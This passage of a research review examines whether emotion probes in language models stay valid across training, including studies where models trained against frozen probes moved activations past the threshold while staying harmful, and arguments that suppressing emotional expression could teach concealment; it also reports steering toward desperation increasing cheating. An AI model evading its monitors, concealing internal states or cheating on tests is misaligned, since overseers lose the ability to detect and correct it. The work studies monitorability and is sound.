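AUROC is also limited because it depends only on how a probe ranks texts, while most monitors use a fixed threshold. If an alarm went off at a "fear" score of 0.8, it would miss all the rotated stories at 0.77, even though the probe still ranked them all above the calm stories. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models that learned to satisfy a frozen probe moved their activations across its threshold but kept the unwanted behaviour. Researchers should therefore count errors at the threshold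 they use, as well as calculate AUROC.

Researchers also need to test the label at the layer and text position where they use it. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their post-trained versions. The probes transferred between the two with little loss at positions within the text. But post-training had reorganised the information at the position where the model gives its answer, and in some models had degraded it. Similarly, a "fear" label might still work on the user's words after post-training but fail at the colon before the assistant's reply.

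### Why a stable emotion geometry isn't enough

Emotion geometry is the pattern of similarities among a model's emotion vectors. Researchers can compare it between two checkpoints as Jeong did between models, by correlating the two tables of pairwise similarities. But if a rotation R applies to every vector, then for any two emotion vectors v_i and v_j

(Rv_i) · (Rv_j) = v_i · v_j

because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. The whole table stays the same, however far the vectors have turned.

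In this situation, a frozen label can come to fit a different emotion better than its own. Suppose the vector for "fear" is (1, 0) and the vector for "anger" is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. Training then turns both vectors clockwise by 53 degrees. "Anger" is now at (1, 0) and "fear" at (0.6, −0.8), and their similarity is still 0.6. But the frozen "fear" label, still at (1, 0), now scores angry texts at 1 and frightening texts at only 0.6.

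Hollowell found a milder mismatch of this kind in Gemma 2 9B. The base and post-trained models had almost identical similarity tables (agreement above 0.99). Hollowell applied one set of 171 emotion vectors to both models' activations on the same 500 neutral dialogues. With each model's average activation subtracted, the two models' average scores for the emotions had a correlation of −0.12. A few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement, and neutral dialogues can't show how well the labels would work on emotional text. Even so, nobody could have predicted this result from the similarity tables.

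The correlation between tables can also miss changes in scale. Jeong points out that it stays the same if every similarity in a table is rescaled by the same linear function. For example, if each similarity S became 0.5 + 0.5S, the similarity between fear and calm could go from −0.7 to 0.15. All the emotions would be much more alike and probably harder to tell apart, but the correlation between the original and rescaled tables would be exactly 1.

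A change in a single label is also easy to overlook. In a table of similarities between 171 emotions, "fear" appears in only 170 of the 14,535 pairs, or about 1.2%. A label's own similarities are therefore a better check on that label than the overall correlation.

A low correlation can also be misleading. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, Jeong found that activations for unrelated sentences had an average similarity of 0.997. That model's emotion table correlated at only about 0.2 with those of all the other models, including its own post-trained version. When activations all point in nearly the same direction, small errors can dominate the table, so Jeong treats comparisons as unreliable above a similarity of about 0.95. Ordinary significance tests don't help, because each emotion appears in many pairs, so the table's entries aren't independent.

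High agreement can also come from the stories rather than the models. Using only the words in the stories, Hollowell matched about 88% of the 171 emotions between two sets of stories on different topics.

Similarity tables are most useful for comparing separately trained models. Within one training run, they can show that some emotions have moved relative to others, but not that a frozen label still works.

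### Finding a change in coverage

Suppose researchers fit a "fear" label to an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples with agreed emotion labels. All the frightening stories in the set involve burglars, and their average activation is (1, 0) both before and after training. The activation for a message from a user waiting for medical results changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8) during training, so its "fear" score falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

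None of the comparisons based on the anchor set can detect this. The difference of means depends only on the activations for texts in the set, which doesn't include the medical message. The refitted direction is the same as the old one, so the cosine between them is 1. Both labels are as accurate on burglars as before, and the similarity table hasn't changed. Adding more burglar stories wouldn't help.

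What they need is new cases of the kind that the label will meet in use, with emotion labels from human readers who haven't seen the model's scores. They can then calculate

agreement = texts on which the label and the readers agree / all texts

at both checkpoints. Suppose readers judge that 40 messages about medical results express fear. If the label detects 36 of them before training and 14 afterwards, agreement on these messages has fallen from 90% to 35%.

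The new cases should also include texts that aren't frightening, because a concept can expand as well as shrink. After a model is trained on code, its "fear" concept might start to activate on "kill the process" or "fatal error". A test that used only messages from frightened users would not detect this.

Researchers should report each kind of case separately. If half of the frightening stories in the anchor set had been about medical results, the average activation would have gone from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.4), a rotation of about 30 degrees. The change would have looked like a rotation of "fear" as a whole, when the model had started to represent two kinds of fear differently. Refitting the label would have produced a compromise between the two.

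A change in a label's scores isn't always a fault. An early checkpoint might not have learned that 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol is dangerous, and so give a low "fear" score to a cheerful message about taking that much. If a later checkpoint has learned this and gives the same message a high score, the label has become more accurate, because readers who know about the dose would also find the message alarming. The standard should therefore be the readers' judgement rather than the earlier checkpoint's scores.

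## How far do emotion labels drift in practice?

Most of the evidence on emotion labels comes from comparing a base model with its post-trained version. The emotion geometry hardly changes in those comparisons, but they provide much less evidence about whether each emotion's vector still points the same way, which is what matters to someone who relies on a frozen label.

### Pretraining

A network starts with random weights, so at first it has no "fear" direction to label. Barez and colleagues note that even after features acquire a meaning, their directions keep moving for a while before they settle. A "fear" probe trained during that period could go out of date even though the model already had a concept of fear.

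Tang and colleagues saw this kind of movement in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They trained a CLIP model from scratch and followed 1,000 visual concepts, such as "stripes", at five layers and six checkpoints. Their comparisons start from the tenth pass through the data, because concepts have no meaningful direction in a random network. From then on, the concepts' directions rotated at all five layers. In the last layer, each concept's examples also moved much closer together. The concepts all moved by fairly similar amounts, so no group clearly stabilized before the others.

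No published study appears to have followed emotion vectors through pretraining in this way, but models do have an emotion geometry by the end of pretraining. In Hollowell's October 2026 study of Gemma 2 at three sizes, the leading component of each base model's emotion vectors correlated at 0.71 or 0.72 with human valence ratings. Keeman's probes also distinguished eight emotions in base models at least as well as in post-trained ones. Neither result shows when the emotion concepts appeared or how far their vectors moved afterwards.

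Jeong found that activations for unrelated sentences are more alike in smaller models, and describes a "maturity gradient" from small models to large ones. But a fully trained small model isn't a good substitute for an early checkpoint of a large one. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so someone could test directly how activations change during training.

### Claude before and after post-training

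Sofroniew and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model with the same emotion vectors, taken from the post-trained model. They measured at the colon after "Assistant", on a mixture of neutral and challenging prompts. After post-training, scores rose most for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and fell most for "spiteful". Post-training therefore seemed to move the assistant towards brooding, low-arousal states. On the neutral prompts, the two models' scores correlated at 0.83 across the emotions, so they shared about 69% of their variation.

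This is a frozen label used backwards, since it comes from the later checkpoint and scores the earlier one. If the vectors rotated during post-training, they would fit the base model less well. Suppose both models are equally brooding and equally unplayful, but every emotion vector has turned by about 26 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.9. In the simplest case, the scores would be:

| Label | Base model, its own vectors | Base model, post-trained vectors | Post-trained model | Apparent change |
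|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Playful | −1 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |

The assistant would appear to have become more brooding and less playful, when only the coordinates had changed.

A uniform rotation like this can't fully explain the results in Claude. Multiplying every score by 0.9 would leave the correlation between the two models at 1, but the measured correlation was 0.83. Either the two models represent different emotions at the colon, or some vectors changed more than others. Comparing these results with those from vectors fitted separately to the base model would directly test whether the original vectors kept their meaning.

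Even if the labels were stable, comparing the two models would be a little odd. At the colon, the base model is predicting what some assistant might write, based on the assistants and other characters in its training data, while the post-trained model is preparing a reply as Claude. A rise in "brooding" could therefore correctly reflect a difference between two characters rather than a change in one character's mood.

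### Gemma 2 at three sizes

Hollowell made the most thorough comparison of emotion vectors before and after post-training. The comparison covers Gemma 2 models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions. Hollowell decided in advance the smallest change in each main measure that would count, which was 0.15 for correlations with human ratings.

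| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence ratings, base → tuned | 0.711 → 0.764 | 0.715 → 0.777 | 0.720 → 0.772 |
| Correlation with arousal ratings, base → tuned | 0.499 → 0.363 | 0.577 → 0.554 | 0.668 → 0.578 |
| Agreement between base and tuned scores | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same agreement with each model's average activation removed | 0.833 | −0.121 | 0.954 |

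None of the changes in the first two rows reached the threshold, but they're probably not zero. Valence correlations rose and arousal correlations fell at every size. When Hollowell repeatedly resampled the 45 rated emotions, the average rise for valence stayed between 0.03 and 0.09, and the average fall for arousal between 0.04 and 0.13. Tuning seems to have made the emotion map slightly better at ordering words by pleasantness and slightly worse at ordering them by intensity.

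The similarities between emotions were also nearly the same before and after tuning, with agreement between the base and tuned models above 0.99 at each model size. Resampling the stories within a single model usually gave an agreement of at least 0.9976, so the tuned models did differ slightly from the base models.

The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. They come from applying each tuned model's vectors to both versions on the 500 neutral dialogues. The average scores agreed almost perfectly, but much of that agreement comes from a large component that all the dialogues share. If the average activation points slightly towards "fear", every dialogue gets a slightly higher "fear" score, whatever it's about. Agreement above 0.99 shows that this shared component kept its position relative to the vectors, but not whether "fear" scores still distinguish frightening dialogues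 from dull ones.

The figures calculated after subtracting the average activation, including the −0.121 for the 9B model, aren't a good test of the label either. After the subtraction, the activations average to zero. The figures are nonzero only because Hollowell measured cosines, which scale every activation to length 1. For example, the numbers −3, 1, 1 and 1 have an average of zero, but scaled to length 1 they become −1, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The figures therefore depend on how lopsided the set of dialogues is, not on how strongly any of them expresses an emotion.

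Removing the average activation also shrank the vector behind the scores from a length of about 0.94 to about 0.02, so a few dimensions could dominate it. When Hollowell left out the most variable of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, the agreement rose from −0.121 to 0.77. Leaving out the two most variable raised it to 0.92. Separate halves of the dialogues gave nearly the same result, so the disagreement wasn't random noise.

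Hollowell takes the agreement above 0.99 as support for using one set of vectors on both versions of a model. That's reasonable for average scores on similar text, but not for detecting frightened users.

### Which emotions changed most?

In the 27B model, instruction tuning lowered the scores for "nostalgic", "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty", and raised those for "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "nervous". The changes at 27B had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.17 with those in the 2B and 9B models. If instruction tuning produced one typical emotional profile, we would expect the three sizes to agree more closely, so the 27B scores are weak evidence that tuning teaches an assistant to obey.

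The changes in Gemma also correlated only weakly with those in Claude, at −0.24, 0.23 and 0.03 for the three Gemma sizes. "Reflective" was among the three biggest rises in Claude and the ten biggest falls in Gemma 27B. The models may differ less than these figures suggest, because Hollowell measured averages over neutral dialogues, while Sofroniew and colleagues measured a single token before a reply. Still, there's no good evidence that post-training generally makes language models gloomy.

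Hollowell then predicted from the 27B results that tuning would also lower five named scores, including the three for guilt, on twelve new scenarios. All five fell, but the combined result for the three guilt scores just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The guilt scores also ranked only 35th, 56th and 58th among the 171 emotions for how far they fell. Which emotions appear to change most therefore depends heavily on the text researchers use.

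The geometric results were more consistent. Hollowell placed each emotion on a map of the two leading components, which roughly represent valence and arousal, then aligned the base and tuned maps and measured how far each emotion had moved. At every model size, "regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest, "guilty" among the top six, and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. In the 27B model, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved even further. The full rankings for the 2B and 27B models had a correlation of 0.81.

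Developers train assistants to admit mistakes and apologise for them, which might explain why guilt moved. Hollowell tested more broadly whether tuning moves self-conscious moral emotions, such as shame, pride and guilt, further than other emotions. Hollowell found no clear effect, but with only seven such emotions, the test could have missed a large one.

The map's two components account for only about 40% to 45% of the variation among the vectors, so an emotion could stay in the same place on the map while its vector changed in other ways. After instruction tuning, it would make sense to check the labels for guilt and spite first, but a small movement on the map isn't enough to show that the other labels are still valid.

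### Other families, and one strange Gemma

Jeong compared the emotion similarities in base and instruction-tuned versions of six small models:

| Model | Agreement between base and tuned |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 |

The first five figures are less reassuring when compared with agreement between separate models. The tuned Llama 3.2 3B agreed with its own base version at 0.918 and with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B at 0.919. Yet a frozen probe from one tuned model wouldn't work on the other, because their activations differ in length (3,072 and 4,096 numbers).

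Gemma 3 1B is the exception. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises emotion representations only when the base model hasn't finished developing them. The models' behaviour when Jeong steered them gives this some support. Weak steering made the base model produce empty replies, and stronger steering made it repeat a single word, such as "contemplation". The tuned version could write coherent emotional sentences at low steering strengths.

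But this is only one model, and its measurements are not very reliable. The base version's activations became numerically unstable from about layer 12, so Jeong measured the base version at layer 9 and the tuned version at layer 15. By Jeong's standard, activations for unrelated sentences were also too similar for a reliable comparison, even in the tuned version, where their average similarity was 0.982.

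Jeong treats a wide spread of similarities between emotions as one measure of how well a model distinguishes them, yet the supposedly immature base model had the widest spread in the study. Gemma 2 2B, which isn't much bigger than Gemma 3 1B, showed no comparable reorganisation. Gemma 3 1B may have changed a great deal in post-training, but that isn't strong evidence that small models generally do.

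### Did tuning have opposite effects on Llama and Gemma?

Keeman asked whether instruction tuning makes texts about the same emotion cluster together. The study used texts with emotion words and scenes without them, and measured clustering with a silhouette score. In its standard form, the score for one text is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance from others in its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near zero means that they overlap. If a grief text is on average 9.1 units from other grief texts and 10 units from texts about rage, its score is 0.09.

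After tuning, clustering by emotion rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in Gemma 2 9B. Keeman suggests that the effect of tuning on geometry may depend on the model family. In both models, probes could read emotion about as well after tuning as before. On the scenes without emotion words, the eight-emotion probes' AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.981 in Llama and from 0.989 to 0.987 in Gemma.

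The opposite effects may simply come from comparing different layers. Keeman measured clustering at the layer where each model's probe performed best, and that layer could differ greatly between a base model and its tuned version. The probes were close to perfect at many layers, so tiny differences in performance decided which layer was best. The table shows the best layers on texts with emotion words, alongside the clustering scores.

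| Model | Base: best layer | Base: clustering | Tuned: best layer | Tuned: clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 of 16 | 0.042 | 11 of 16 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.044 | 32 of 32 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33 of 42 | 0.089 | 22 of 42 | 0.038 |

If Keeman used these layers to measure clustering, clustering was stronger at the deeper layer in both larger models. In the 1B model, where the two layers were next to each other, clustering barely changed. So tuning might have had little effect on any of the three models. Measuring the base and tuned versions at the same layer would show whether it did.

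The evidence for clustering was also weak to begin with. Keeman had 12 scenes per emotion and ran 48 tests of whether scenes cluster by emotion across topics, none of which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Hollowell studied the same pair of Gemma 2 9B models with 1,200 stories per emotion and found that the similarities between emotions were almost identical in the two. Averaging hides how scattered the individual texts are, so tuning could have spread Gemma's texts out without moving their averages. A frozen label would then still have the right direction but make more mistakes on individual messages.

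### Evidence from other concepts

No published study appears to have followed emotion labels checkpoint by checkpoint through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning either. Studies of other concepts give indirect evidence of how much such training can change a model's representations.

Nabi found the largest change in Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning on maths. The directions for telling maths problems from factual questions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of 0.453. The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.173 near the middle of the network, and partly recovered in later layers.

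Some of the drop in the middle layers may come from uncertainty in estimating the direction rather than from a change in the direction itself. Nabi estimated the direction in the original model by two methods, a difference of means and a classifier, and their results also agreed least around layer 15, with a similarity of about 0.73. If the examples don't fully determine the direction within one model, we shouldn't expect perfect agreement between two models.

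Tang and colleagues found much smaller changes in two reinforcement learning experiments. When they trained a Qwen model to answer questions about pictures, the directions for visual concepts moved almost entirely in the last layer, by about 13 degrees (1 − cos θ ≈ 0.026). When they trained another Qwen model on 500 maths problems, most of the 18 concepts they tracked hardly changed at any layer. The clearest exception was "minute", whose examples moved closer together in one late layer while its direction stayed fairly stable.

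Their measure can hide a big change, however, because they calculate a concept's direction without subtracting an average. In a toy model, every text has 10 as its first number, and frightening texts average (10, 1) before training and (10, −1) afterwards. By their measure, the movement is

1 − (10×10 + 1×(−1)) / (√101 × √101) ≈ 0.02

This is even smaller than the change they found in the last layer. Yet relative to the average text at (10, 0), the "fear" direction has reversed from (0, 1) to (0, −1). A frozen "fear" label would give frightening texts a negative score.

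The gap between the two studies is partly due to measurement, but Nabi's model also changed more. Its activations had moved a lot overall, even when measured without subtracting an average. Tang and colleagues' training on maths raised their model's accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%. Nabi used a published model that someone else had trained, so we can't tell which part of its training caused the larger change.

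For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the best evidence is from Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra started with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and trained four copies on different tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. Chopra then compared activations on new examples of the same task before and after training, both directly and through the features of a frozen sparse autoencoder. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training:

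| Task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 22, the cosine similarity of 0.96 between activations for the same text before and after training is not evidence that training changed little. In the same tuned Gemma model, Jeong found a slightly higher average similarity, 0.982, between unrelated sentences at layer 15. The comparison is rough because the layers and texts differ.

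The features, by contrast, probably exaggerate the change. Each feature has a threshold below which it counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 now counts as zero, even though the activation has hardly changed. Many such small changes can add up to a large difference in the list of features.

The way researchers build an emotion label therefore affects how easily it drifts. A "fear" label made from sparse autoencoder features could lose some of those features after a fairly small change in the model, while a score along a single direction would change only slightly. Chopra also found that fine-tuning switched features on and off even when they had no apparent connection to the task. So training a model on maths could make its emotion labels drift, even if the training data contains no emotion.

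### Making sense of the different results

The same model can look stable on one measure and show large changes on another. The most stable results mostly come from measures that ignore rotation, such as similarity tables and refitted probes, or from measures dominated by a large shared component, such as raw activation cosines. The largest changes appear when researchers track a particular direction or set of features.

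Layer matters too, and the earliest layers usually change least. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the Gemma models' token embeddings, before any layer had run, and tuning changed their correlation with valence ratings by no more than 0.007. To see what happened deeper in the network, Hollowell measured how much the emotion similarities changed in each third of the layers, as 1 minus the correlation between the base and tuned tables:

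| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| Gemma 2 27B without its last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

The changes were small almost everywhere, but in the last layer of the 27B model the figure was 0.1755. The base version was the unusual one, since its correlation with valence ratings fell by 0.24 over its last two layers, while the tuned version's never declined. Post-training also changed Claude's emotion scores more in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. The final layers are therefore risky for a label that has to work on both versions of a model. The middle layers aren't necessarily safe either, since Nabi's direction rotated most there.

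It's less clear whether larger models have more stable labels. Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Chopra's fine-tuned models, all with about a billion parameters or fewer, showed some of the largest changes. But the studies of these models used different measures from Hollowell's, and within Gemma 2 the changes in emotion scores were no more predictable at 27B than at 2B.

The type of training probably matters less than how much it changes the model. Pretraining moves concepts most because it builds them from nothing. After pretraining, light reinforcement learning on maths left most concepts unchanged in one Qwen model, while another version trained on maths had changed throughout most of the network. So knowing that a developer used "reinforcement learning" or "fine-tuning" isn't enough to decide whether a label needs checking.

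The most useful missing measurement for emotions is the cosine similarity between each emotion's base vector and its tuned vector. Hollowell's tuning results don't include it, but Hollowell has published the vectors for all six Gemma 2 models, so anyone with an ordinary computer could calculate the 171 similarities at each size. If the similarity for "fear" is close to 1, a frozen label has a good chance of staying valid through instruction tuning. If it's closer to the 0.45 that Nabi found for a different concept, the vector has rotated a lot despite the almost perfect agreement in emotion geometry, and the next step would be to test the frozen label on frightening texts.

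## What happens when a model is trained against its own labels?

In the cases of drift described so far, the label played no part in training. Training a model on maths doesn't reward it for moving its "desperate" direction away from a probe, so any mismatch is a side effect. But if developers reward the model for a low "desperate" score, training favours anything that lowers the score, whether it changes the state or only stops the probe from detecting it.

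Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and its "desperate" direction is (1, 0). Desperate characters in stories are at (2, 0), and so is the assistant when its tests keep failing. An untroubled assistant is at (0, 0). Developers then penalise the score until it reaches zero for the failing assistant, which could happen in any of these ways:

| Result of training | Desperate character | Failing assistant | Untroubled assistant | Failing assistant's score, old label | Failing assistant's score, refitted label |
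|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| The state changes | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Desperation rotates | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Everything shifts | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Developers presumably want training to change the model's state, so that it still recognises desperation in a story but doesn't react to failing tests in the same way. Training could instead rotate or shift the model's representations. The untroubled assistant and the one facing failing tests would then be as far apart as before, and the later layers could adapt and keep producing the same behaviour. The old label gives zero in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. The refitted label's direction runs from the untroubled assistant to the desperate character, and its scores are measured from the untroubled assistant.

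A linear probe is easy to evade this way. Its score is z = w · h + b, so the most efficient way to lower z is to move the activation h directly against w. A training method that calculates how z depends on the model's weights will push h in that direction, and nothing in the formula distinguishes evasion from a real change in what the probe is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

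### Frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), models learned to satisfy frozen probes. The study also tested a remedy. The researchers used probe scores as the only signal for making models harmless or honest. For harmlessness, they started with two models that readily helped with harmful requests: an early Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

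Training minimised

loss = probe term + β × KL term

For a single probe, the probe term is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over the tokens of the model's reply, where a positive z means that the probe detects harmfulness or dishonesty. A token with z = 2 costs 3, one with z = −0.4 costs 0.6, and one with z = −1.5 costs nothing. The KL term penalises departures from the original model. For each token of an ordinary, harmless answer, it is

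Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p)

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and current models give to each possible token. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current one gives both 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. With β = 4, the value used for Llama, this costs 0.77. The model is therefore free to change its harmful replies but pays for changing its ordinary ones.

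At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, the probe scored the replies, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights. They then either left the probe frozen, trained it a little further on the model's new activations, or replaced it with one fitted from scratch. Every refit used the same anchor set of 750 harmful and 750 benign texts.

The table gives results for a single linear probe. Another language model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how well a new probe, fitted after training, separated harmful from benign texts.

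| Probe during training | Mistral: harmfulness | Llama: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continually updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the probe term fell to zero while the models remained quite harmful. The activations for harmful and benign replies had shifted in the same direction, until the harmful ones were also on the safe side of the probe's boundary. This is the "everything shifts" case in the toy model, so a new probe could still tell the two kinds of reply apart.

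Updating the probe removes the benefit of such a shift, because the boundary moves with the activations. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow the model. The model could then lower the loss only by writing replies that resembled the benign examples, and harmfulness fell sharply. The researchers also tried a set of 16 non-linear probes, any of which could flag a token. When they kept updating these probes, harmfulness fell to 0.01 in Mistral and 0.05 in Llama.

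Training against updated probes also made the model more honest. The original Qwen model was honest on 47% of 100 prompts from MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. After training, the figure was between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a probe-trained one objected that the claim was false. The study reports honesty results only for updated probes, so its comparison of updated and frozen probes uses only the harmfulness results.

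New probes could also still detect dishonesty, with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the kind of lies used in training. On the MASK answers, a new probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training hardly damaged the label, but even before training it was not very good at detecting lies told under the kind of pressure MASK applies.

Another weakness of the harmlessness results is that the trained models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies, especially Mistral's, were repetitive or made no sense. A probe penalty specifies only what a reply shouldn't resemble, which leaves open what the model should say instead.

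### Would this work for emotions?

The study didn't test emotion labels, but frozen probes would probably fail for them too, because a shift in activations lowers any linear score, regardless of what the probe detects. If developers trained a model against a frozen "desperate" vector, a low score would therefore probably mean very little.

It's harder to predict whether updated probes would succeed. People can check whether a reply is harmless by reading it, and compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer without pressure. Desperation can't be checked as directly, because steering Claude towards it increased cheating without always making Claude sound desperate. Developers could measure cheating instead, penalising the "desperate" score on some coding tasks and counting cheats on others. But if Peiris is right that cheating depends on the situation rather than the emotion, the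 penalty could remove the desperation and leave the cheating unchanged.

The anchor set is another problem, because most emotion examples are stories about characters. In the toy model, suppose training moves the failing assistant to (0, 2) but leaves desperate characters at (2, 0). A label refitted on the stories is still (1, 0), so it gives the assistant a score of zero. Claude currently uses much the same emotion vectors for any speaker, but a penalty on the assistant's score would create pressure to separate them. The harmfulness probes had a similar gap, since the researchers refitted them on existing texts and not on the model's own replies. The models' behaviour improved anyway, so training evidently didn't rely on this loophole, but its use would be much harder to notice with an emotion.

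A penalty could also remove useful representations. The "desperate" vector, for example, responds to users facing eviction, and an assistant should recognise their situation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all representations of negative emotions might leave a model unable to respond properly to worrying events. Developers could reduce this risk by including conversations with distressed users in the KL term, so that training discourages changes in how the model answers them.

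### Training Gemma to stay calm

Developers can also train against what a model writes, without using a probe. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, did this with Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write distressed responses when users keep rejecting its answers. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and replied with variations of "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model rated each response from 0 to 10 for frustration, and the researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high.

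After eight turns of this, more than 70% of Gemma's conversations showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One reply that scored 10 for frustration announced a breakdown in capital letters, followed by a long row of sad faces. Shah repeated parts of the experiment over 20 turns in *Gemma Gets Help* and found that Gemma's average frustration kept rising. Soligo and colleagues traced the problem to post-training, because the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed fairly similar levels of distress.

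To reduce it, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(β [ln(p(calm) / p₀(calm)) − ln(p(frustrated) / p₀(frustrated))])

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the whole reply, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the calm reply becomes more likely and the frustrated one less likely. The formula contains no activations, so it does not specify what happens inside the model.

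The researchers got calm replies by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as a reminder not to take tricky puzzles personally. They kept the replies that scored 0 or 1, deleted the reassurance from the prompts, and paired these replies with ones that scored 3 or more. The preferred replies were calm only in a relative sense, since one that scored 0 includes the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

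Training on 280 pairs cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs were about number puzzles, but frustration also fell on factual and opinion questions, and the model's scores on maths, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't drop. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies did not reduce frustration.

DPO made Gemma much less likely to start a breakdown, but the trained model could still continue one. When the researchers gave it the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model.

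### Did Gemma's internal states change?

Soligo and colleagues looked for signs that training had changed more than the wording, repeating DPO with only some layers allowed to change. Adjusting the last 20 layers had little effect, but adjusting only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them. If the model had only learned to filter emotional words at the end, changing the final layers should have been enough. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a model's middle layers could also compute whether to hide an emotion.

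They also measured emotion inside the model. They sorted about 1,200 emotional tokens into Ekman's six basic emotions and calculated how strongly each layer's activations favoured those tokens, compared with ordinary chats. In 12 highly frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one. Both models processed the same text, so calmer replies in the trained model's input can't explain the difference.

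However, this measure detects emotion through the words that an activation favours, and DPO had trained the model not to write emotional words. The measure would therefore miss a state that no longer led to emotional vocabulary, much as a frozen label misses a concept that has rotated. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because the only ground truth is the emotional tone of the text.

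A stronger test would be to fit emotion vectors separately in the original and trained models, then compare their scores at the point where frustration used to begin. Researchers could also check whether the calmer Gemma cheats or gives up less often. The evidence so far suggests that negative emotion representations weakened along with their expression, but part of the drop could come from a change in how the model encodes them.

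### Does suppressing emotion teach concealment?

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that penalising emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. They add that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They present this as a possibility, and the evidence for its steps varies a lot:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
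|---|---|
| An emotion concept can affect behaviour without showing in the text | Shown in Claude by steering |
| Penalising expression leaves the concept active | Not shown for emotions; the limited evidence from Gemma points the other way |
| The model learns a general habit of concealment | No direct test |
| The habit spreads to unrelated dishonesty | An analogy with other kinds of training |

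The steering result shows that concealment is possible, but not that training produces it. Researchers added the "desperate" vector themselves, and nobody had rewarded the model for sounding composed while the vector was active.

An experiment on toxic language gives some indirect evidence that training on text can make internal states harder to read. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, applied DPO to a small Gemma model. For each prompt, the model wrote five replies, and either a text classifier or a set of probes picked the least and most toxic as a pair. After training, they fitted new probes to see whether toxicity was still readable.

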